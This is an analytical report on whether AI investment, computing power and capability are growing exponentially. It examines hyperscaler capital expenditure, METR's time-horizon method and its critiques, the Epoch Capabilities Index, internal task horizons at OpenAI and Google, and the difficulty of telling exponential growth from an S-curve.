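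From 2024 to 2026, spending is set to rise from about $250 billion to about $730 billion, an average of 71% a year. Growth in each year is uncertain because estimates for 2025 vary with the definition used. Axios gives $359 billion for the four companies, which would mean growth of 44% in 2025 and 103% in 2026. Steady growth of 71% would have required $427 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle and new finance leases, gives nearly $500 billion for that year. The apparent acceleration from 2025 to 2026 therefore comes at least partly from mixing definitions. The 84% rise in the third quarter is a more consistent comparison, and it is only modestly above the earlier trend.

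Since 2023, growth in capital expenditure has been close to exponential and more than twice as fast as before. Three and a half years is a short record, but one forecast based on the trend is consistent with current company guidance. Epoch AI extrapolated from data up to 2025 that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, and noted that company statements and analysts suggested less. Guidance from the four companies other than Oracle now totals $720–740 billion. If Oracle only repeats the $35 billion it spent in 2025, the total for all five will be $755–775 billion.

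For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will likely reach a trillion dollars. That would be a slowdown to 37% growth. Staying on the trend of the past two years would take about $1.25 trillion.

### How much of the spending is for AI?

None of the four companies reports how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI. Amazon's plan for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud division, which also runs many non-AI services, accounted for about 65% of the company's spending in the third quarter.

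The growth, however, is mostly due to AI. Amazon (2026) reports that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months and attributes the increase primarily to AI. If spending on everything else has barely changed, AI spending must be growing faster than the total. Suppose half of the $250 billion spent in 2024 was for AI and the other half stayed at $125 billion. AI spending would then have risen from $125 billion to $605 billion by 2026, or 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the total.

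### From dollars to computing power

The growth in spending is consistent with the growth in computing power. If companies spend 1.7 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, the amount they buy should grow 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. A little over half of this growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. If capital expenditure stopped rising, the computing power sold would still grow by about half each year for as long as chips kept improving at this rate.

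The match is closer than the data justify. If AI spending grows 2.2-fold a year, as in the example above, the same calculation gives 3.3-fold growth. If we also allow for the uncertainty in chip performance per dollar, growth could be from about 2.3-fold to 3.7-fold.

The calculation also compares four companies' spending with the whole world's chip purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the four and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their purchases probably grew faster than everyone else's. Some of this year's spending is also on buildings that will not hold chips until later. Some of these errors push the result up and others down. The figures for spending, chip prices and chip sales come from largely separate records, and the calculation shows that they are roughly consistent, but it can't confirm any of the three growth rates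 to within 10% or 20%.

### Compared with the US economy

The four companies' capital expenditure was equivalent to 0.2% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2016, 0.9% in 2024 and about 2.3% now, two years later. GDP was about $19 trillion in 2016 and $29 trillion in 2024, and is now roughly $32 trillion a year. The percentages compare sizes and are not shares of US output, since some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips are imported.

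Global corporate investment in AI companies looks less dramatic relative to US GDP. It equaled about 1.5% of GDP at the 2021 peak and 1.9% in 2025. Even the most expensive known training run, at $500 million, is negligible by this measure.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle also account for a growing share of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies. Their share rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), and analysts' forecasts imply that it will reach 52% by 2028.

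If capital expenditure kept growing 71% a year while GDP grew 5% in current dollars, the four companies would be spending about $6 trillion in 2030, or 16% of US GDP. Three of the four already spent more cash than they brought in last quarter, so they would need far higher revenue or outside money to approach that level. A slowdown within a few years is therefore much easier to predict for capital expenditure than for training costs, which could triple every year until 2030 and still be below 0.5% of GDP.

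## Has the capability of AI models grown exponentially?

Computing power is measured in operations and investment in dollars, but capability has no natural unit, so whether it has grown exponentially depends on how researchers measure it. METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months until early 2025 and about every 3.6 months now. The best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly since late 2024, but the two results agree closely once their scales are compared.

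### Why test scores can't answer the question

Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, report the percentage that a model gets right, so scores can't go above 100%. If a model already scores 90%, its successor can score at most 1.11 times as much, however much more capable it is.

Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical test question correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow by a factor of 2.72 every year. A model that starts at 12% would score 27% a year later, then 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These scores form an S-curve that flattens after the third year, even though the odds keep growing at the same rate. Switching to a harder test would only start another S-curve.

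METR and Epoch AI get around the limit by estimating both how hard each task or test is and how well each model does on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of the data by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that there are typically about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human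 timing and relies on an expert's figure.

METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, with software that lets it use a computer. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task for humans, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

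If a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, the natural logarithms of its odds are ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.2 and ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.2. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by 2.4/4 = 0.6, which is β if the logarithms of h and t are to base 2. The log-odds reach zero, a 50% chance of success, two doublings above 15 minutes, so the model's horizon is one hour. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once instead of to two groups.

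A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a one-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every one-hour task. GPT-5, from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

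Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In METR's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. METR's line through all the record-setting models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential.

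### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks behind the original seven-month estimate and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows METR's doubling times for both sets.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (days) | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set (170 tasks) | 2019–2025 | 196 | 3.6 |
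| Original set | since 2023 | 165 | 4.6 |
| Original set | since 2024 | 109 | 10 |
| Revised set (228 tasks) | since 2023 | 131 | 6.9 |
| Revised set | since 2024 | 89 | 17 |

About half of the drop from 196 to 131 days comes from the change in tasks. On the revised set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

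The other half comes from looking only at recent models, and it suggests growth really has sped up, since the doubling time also shortens on the original tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Epoch AI later dated the change to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models, and estimated that the trend became 40% faster.

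It is much harder to tell whether this was a single slope change or part of a super-exponential trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) finds that four quite different curves fit the data about equally well.

According to METR's progress report (2026), even the enlarged set was "nearly saturated" by February 2026, meaning that the best models could do almost every task in it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks with checkable answers and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The update also has more open-ended tasks, on which models remain weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

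*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, had estimated the same rate, tenfold growth a year, from the January revision. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. As of November 2026, METR's figures show no slowdown.

### How uncertain are the horizons?

Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

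The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. It had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Running a model more times on the same tasks helps less than adding tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, when independent runs would have agreed in only about 60%.

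A single task can change a model's horizon considerably. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and a model completes six of them. With β at 0.6, as before, its horizon is 26 hours. If it completes seven, its horizon is 43 hours.

A nearly saturated task set also makes the results more sensitive to the details of the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

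For the same reason, comparing horizons across different sets of tasks is risky. The increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November suggests a doubling time of eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was four months.

The growth rate itself holds up better. METR treats the human times as exact, although they come from a few people per task. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in them:

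- The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or less than two weeks for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

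METR suspects that its human completion times are longer than an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one that failed attempts cause. As with the estimates of training compute, neither error affects the growth rate much if it changes all the figures by a similar factor.

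An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, but lacks the data to test it, that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimates. Suppose METR's estimates for five-minute tasks are accurate, but a task it puts at eight hours would really take 16. Progress from five minutes to eight hours, which looks like 6.6 doublings, would then be 7.6. The true doubling time would be 13% shorter, so METR would have underestimated the growth rate.

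### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It does not require data on how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach, which is based on item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

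Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(a(C − D))

where a is a number for each benchmark that determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A benchmark comes out as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

This lets the index keep rising after scores on a benchmark approach 100%. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one have the same a. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one, and a newer model scores 95% and 50%. The newer model's log-odds are 2.9 higher on both, so both benchmarks give the same gap between the models. A third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 95%, which puts it another 2.9 above the second. On the easy benchmark alone, the three models would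 have scored 50%, 95% and 99.7%, and the second improvement would have looked about a tenth as large as the first.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Epoch AI calculates the rise of 14 points a year from 13 reasoning models that each set a record when released, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model is much more than 2 points, or about two months of progress, from the fitted line. For ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the rise was only 6 points a year.

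The size of the speed-up depends on how one divides the data. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the models by date instead of by type, and went back to December 2021. It found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase rather than 2.3-fold. Epoch AI also cautions that the speed-up may be smaller outside programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

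By mid-August 2026 no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the trend line had reached 164.5. Both values are within the 90% range that Epoch AI gives for the next record, 161.2 to 169.9. Fable 5's record had also stood for less time than the one OpenAI's o1 set in December 2024, which lasted until the end of March 2025.

Anthropic's progress may have sped up more recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AECI, a related index for Anthropic's models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR is unsure of the cause, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

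Epoch AI's public scores show something similar. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Some of this faster rise was catching up, because Anthropic's best model was 3 points below the record in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026. Anthropic's progress could therefore have sped up a great deal without the record rising much faster than before.

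### Why one measure is exponential and the other linear

The two formulas are nearly the same, with Epoch AI's C and D in place of METR's log h and log t. If both measures track the same underlying progress, C should rise in proportion to the logarithm of the time horizon. If C rose by a fixed number of points each year, the time horizon would then grow by a fixed factor each year.

As a rough check, the table uses published figures to compare later models with GPT-4 of March 2023, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and an ECI score of 126.2.

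| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI score | Points gained since GPT-4 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 4.1 | 141.8 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 5.1 | 147.1 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 min | 4.9 | 143.0 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 5.9 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 6.5 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 7.7 | 155.0 | 28.8 | 3.7 |

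Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 3.8 points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 3.3 months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The 6 points a year for models without reasoning would mean a doubling every 7.6 months, close to the seven months METR first reported. So the exponential growth in the horizon and the linear growth in the index appear to describe the same progress, including the same speed-up.

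The two measures agree impressively well given how different their designs are, but they aren't fully independent. Both rely heavily on programming tasks, and developers train their models for this kind of test. Seven models are also a small sample. Most of the time horizons predate METR's March correction, though a 20% change is only a third of a doubling.

Nguyen and Fithian found much the same relationship within METR's own data. They estimated each model's ability without assuming that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of its length. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own revised time horizons do. METR's chart therefore tracks ability very well, whether or not the hours on its axis are right.

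The index's linear growth is therefore not evidence that AI progress is slower than exponential. Epoch AI could replace each score C with e^C and each difficulty D with e^D, and rewrite the formula to match. Every predicted test score would stay the same, but the index would grow exponentially. The straight line does suggest that progress on a wide range of tests has been steady since September 2024, and faster than before.

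METR's result supports the more specific claim that the length of self-contained software tasks models can complete has grown exponentially. It can support this because it measures length in hours, which have meaning outside the test. But a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, and the tasks are unlike much real work.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Correcting for this matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moves some of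 their estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

Difficulty could level off again among tasks that take people several days, where METR's revised set had almost no data. If it does, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises more steeply there, horizons could grow more slowly while models keep improving at the same pace.

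## Does the answer change with the scale or the kind of work measured?

METR's time horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours of human work on METR's own tasks. The same progress can look linear on another scale. The horizon can be dozens of times shorter for other kinds of work, but there is much less evidence on whether it also grows more slowly.

### Equal steps on a scale

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that nobody can say whether AI capability in general is growing exponentially, because no measure of it has the right kind of scale. Saying that growth is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, such as degrees Celsius. Saying that something grows by a constant factor also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

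A test score has a true zero and equal steps as a count of correct answers, but not as a measure of ability. A pupil who gets 80 questions out of 100 right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 40, but few people would say twice as good. Lewis thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem. Its formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The index ranks models fairly reliably, but the distances between them depend partly on which curve is assumed, and other curves can fit the scores about as well.

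Time horizons seem to avoid the problem because hours have a true zero. But Lewis finds that a model's horizon can be predicted closely from its raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks it completes. Each 6 percentage points of raw score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon:

horizon = h0 · 2^((s − s0)/6)

Here s is the raw score, and h0 is the horizon at some starting score s0. The table applies the formula to an imaginary series of models whose raw score rises by 6 points a year.

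| Year | Raw score | Time horizon | Horizon gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 7.5 min | |
| 1 | 52% | 15 min | 7.5 min |
| 2 | 58% | 30 min | 15 min |
| 3 | 64% | 1 hour | 30 min |
| 4 | 70% | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 | 76% | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The second column is linear and the third is exponential, although both describe the same models. Real models show the same pattern. A comment on *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, lists raw scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times o3's, close to the 2.8 times that the formula gives.

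Lewis rejects equating hours with capability mainly because the results would be absurd. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any exponential with a short doubling time will produce similar comparisons.

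### Is human time a meaningful unit?

One reply is that hours are at least less arbitrary than raw scores. A METR employee, commenting on *How to game the METR plot* in a personal capacity, explained that the two are closely linked because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and models' raw scores on them have risen roughly linearly.

This reply has some merit, because the raw score depends on how many tasks of each length METR included. Suppose METR had used ten tasks for every extra hour of length. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight would then have added about 40 completed tasks, and doubling it again to 16 would have added about 80. The raw score would have curved upward for the same models, while their horizons would have stayed about the same.

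But the length of a task also depends on who does it. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their skill. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that takes a specialist an afternoon, without being dozens of times less able. If Lewis is right, the exponential growth in horizons reflects how people slow down on hard tasks as much as it reflects progress in AI. The data fit both descriptions, so they can't settle this.

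A better test is whether hours predict anything of practical interest, and the results are mixed. In January 2026, METR published a note on the limits of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors, which mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark in which each programming task has a price. The price should roughly reflect how long the work takes, but OpenAI found that it did not correlate with models' success, and the note's author does not know why.

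Longer horizons also don't save labour in proportion, although human time is a meaningful unit for the size of a task. In METR's experiments, software developers using AI ranged from about 20% slower to 20% faster over a period when horizons grew from about one hour to five. METR explains that a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

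### Could the speed-up be an artefact?

Time horizons and Epoch AI's index both show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suspects that both may share the same distortion.

METR's original task set combined 66 very short tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds, with longer tasks that have many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, it will finish about 35% of such jobs. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60%. Because a small gain on single steps produces a large gain on whole jobs, a model series that improves steadily can seem to speed up when it moves from short tasks to long ones. Frontier models moved to the longer tasks around 2024.

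A strange result supports the idea that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task. If the data are edited so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's index may have a similar problem. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do, and many of the new ones test the multi-step reasoning that recent models are trained for.

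Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive. Even if the whole factor of 1.5 carried over into the index, it would explain only part of the 2.3-fold speed-up between ordinary and reasoning models. The argument also gives more reason to doubt the size of the speed-up than the current growth rate, since today's leading models are well past the short tasks.

### Do METR's tasks mislead?

In 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics were public. AI companies were working hard on these skills, so they could have raised their models' horizons, even unintentionally, without making the models better at other work.

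A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take between two and four hours.

The essay's claim that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve has not held up. No curve would have produced steady growth if models had stopped completing more tasks. When the METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a quite different one, the trend was still exponential. Another reader estimated success rates near each task length without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend, with wider margins of error. The essay's author then largely accepted that the choice of curve didn't matter.

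The small number of tasks is a more serious problem, and METR agrees that it had become one by January 2026. Its note gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. The author defends the long-run doubling time but says he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that METR's data are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. He makes three main criticisms:

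- About a third of the longer software tasks had public solutions, which models may have memorised.
- METR recruited the people who set the human times mainly through its employees' contacts, and paid them by the hour. There were bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task could earn one of them.
- These people often didn't know the code they were working on. When METR gave some of them problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster.

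The usual defence is that such errors change the level of the horizons but not their growth rate. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes seconds, but might save a lot on one that takes a newcomer all day.

Suppose experts are no faster on one-minute tasks but ten times faster on eight-hour tasks, with the advantage growing steadily in between. Progress from one minute to eight hours would then be 5.6 doublings rather than the apparent 8.9. Growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of seven months would become 11 months, and one of 3.6 months would become 5.7.

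METR considers a large error in the long-run growth rate unlikely because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. It concedes that it could have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025, because it has so few human timings for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't settle the matter, because it could not test for errors that grow with task length.

### Messier work and other skills

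METR's original paper scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as irreversible mistakes and unclear measures of success. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. But the paper dates from March 2025, so it didn't test today's models. It also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, but only for METR's tasks, which are all fairly tidy compared with office work.

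The length of the time horizon differs even more between skills. METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If both kinds of horizon doubled every seven months, screen-based work would be about three to four years behind software and mathematics.

Even in software, work that passes a test may not be acceptable. In March 2026, METR examined fixes that recent AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. If that share were the same for every model, even an agent whose fixes all passed the tests would have only about half of them accepted. But the agents had no chance to revise their work after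 feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their models do tasks set by company staff. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

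OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up about where agents speed up research and where their performance remains uneven.

At an 80% success rate, Naam found that horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. He also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these compare the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

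The choice of success rate accounts for some of the gap. If OpenAI's agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks around three hours long, a logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model is 27 hours, or about 13 times as long. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests the gap is much smaller at 50% than at 80%.

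Critics have raised three objections to Naam's comparison. One is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, but this can't explain most of the gap. For the models compared earlier, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, horizons estimated from the index differed from METR's measurements by well under a factor of three, and even a threefold error would leave gaps of 11-fold and 14-fold.

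Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead. That could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare models from the same company. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. METR has seen internal evidence from Anthropic, but says much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations.

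The strongest objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing or the research idea doesn't work. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as in the earlier example, the impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds.

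If 19% of the tasks were impossible, the same calculation would explain the whole 33-fold gap. But OpenAI's agents should then complete about 72% of tasks that take two to four hours, and they complete only 46%. Impossible tasks may therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but probably not all of it.

A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at METR's latest rate real work would be only about 18 months behind the tests. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October is harder to dismiss. At METR's rate, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled in those four months. A fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain the slow growth, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor throughout.

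But the mix of work may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If a three-hour task in October was harder for AI than a three-hour task in June, the internal horizon would understate the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Naam's finding is a good reason to doubt that real work is keeping pace with the tests, but showing that growth is slower would require a longer record with a stable mix of tasks.

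Neither company claims that its overall research has sped up as fast as the horizons have grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people are still involved.

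### Work that is hard to check

Real work often lacks the clear, quick feedback that METR's tasks provide. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, mostly in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Developers can also train models on anything that a program can grade, so METR thinks it is difficult to build automatically graded tests that don't overestimate real-world performance.

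METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at this kind of work too. On the test-design task, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But these ratings only rank models and don't measure how far apart they are, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

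## Can the data so far tell an exponential from an S-curve?

The data so far can only partly tell an exponential from an S-curve. METR's time horizons rule out an S-curve that was about to flatten in 2025, because later models went far beyond its ceiling. But an S-curve with a ceiling hundreds of times higher than today's horizons would still fit the data, because its early part is almost identical to an exponential.

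### Why early growth doesn't show where the ceiling is

For a logistic curve with growth rate r, ceiling K and its inflection point at time m, the formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before the inflection point, e^(−r(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

x(t) ≈ K·e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

Early on, an S-curve is approximately an exponential with growth rate r and starting value K·e^(−rm), where K is the ceiling and m is the time of the inflection point. Early data therefore give r and the starting value, but not K and m separately. A ceiling ten times as high produces nearly the same early curve if the inflection point comes 3.3 doublings later, which is just under two years at a doubling time of seven months.

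With perfect measurements one could still calculate the ceiling, because three points at equal intervals determine a logistic curve. If y0, y1 and y2 are 1 divided by the three measurements, then

K = (y0 + y2 − 2·y1) / (y0·y2 − y1²)

Suppose the best model's horizon is 1 minute, then 8 minutes two years later, and about 64 minutes two years after that. The table shows how the ceiling depends on the last measurement.

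| Last measurement | Difference from 64 minutes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 min | −22% | 176 min |
| 56 min | −12.5% | 344 min |
| 60 min | −6% | 736 min |
| 64 min | 0 | none (exponential growth) |
| 68 min | +6% | none (faster than exponential) |

A 6% error in one measurement determines whether there is a ceiling at all, and real errors are much larger. On METR's revised tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR did not fit a logistic curve to its horizons, partly because with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. For models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

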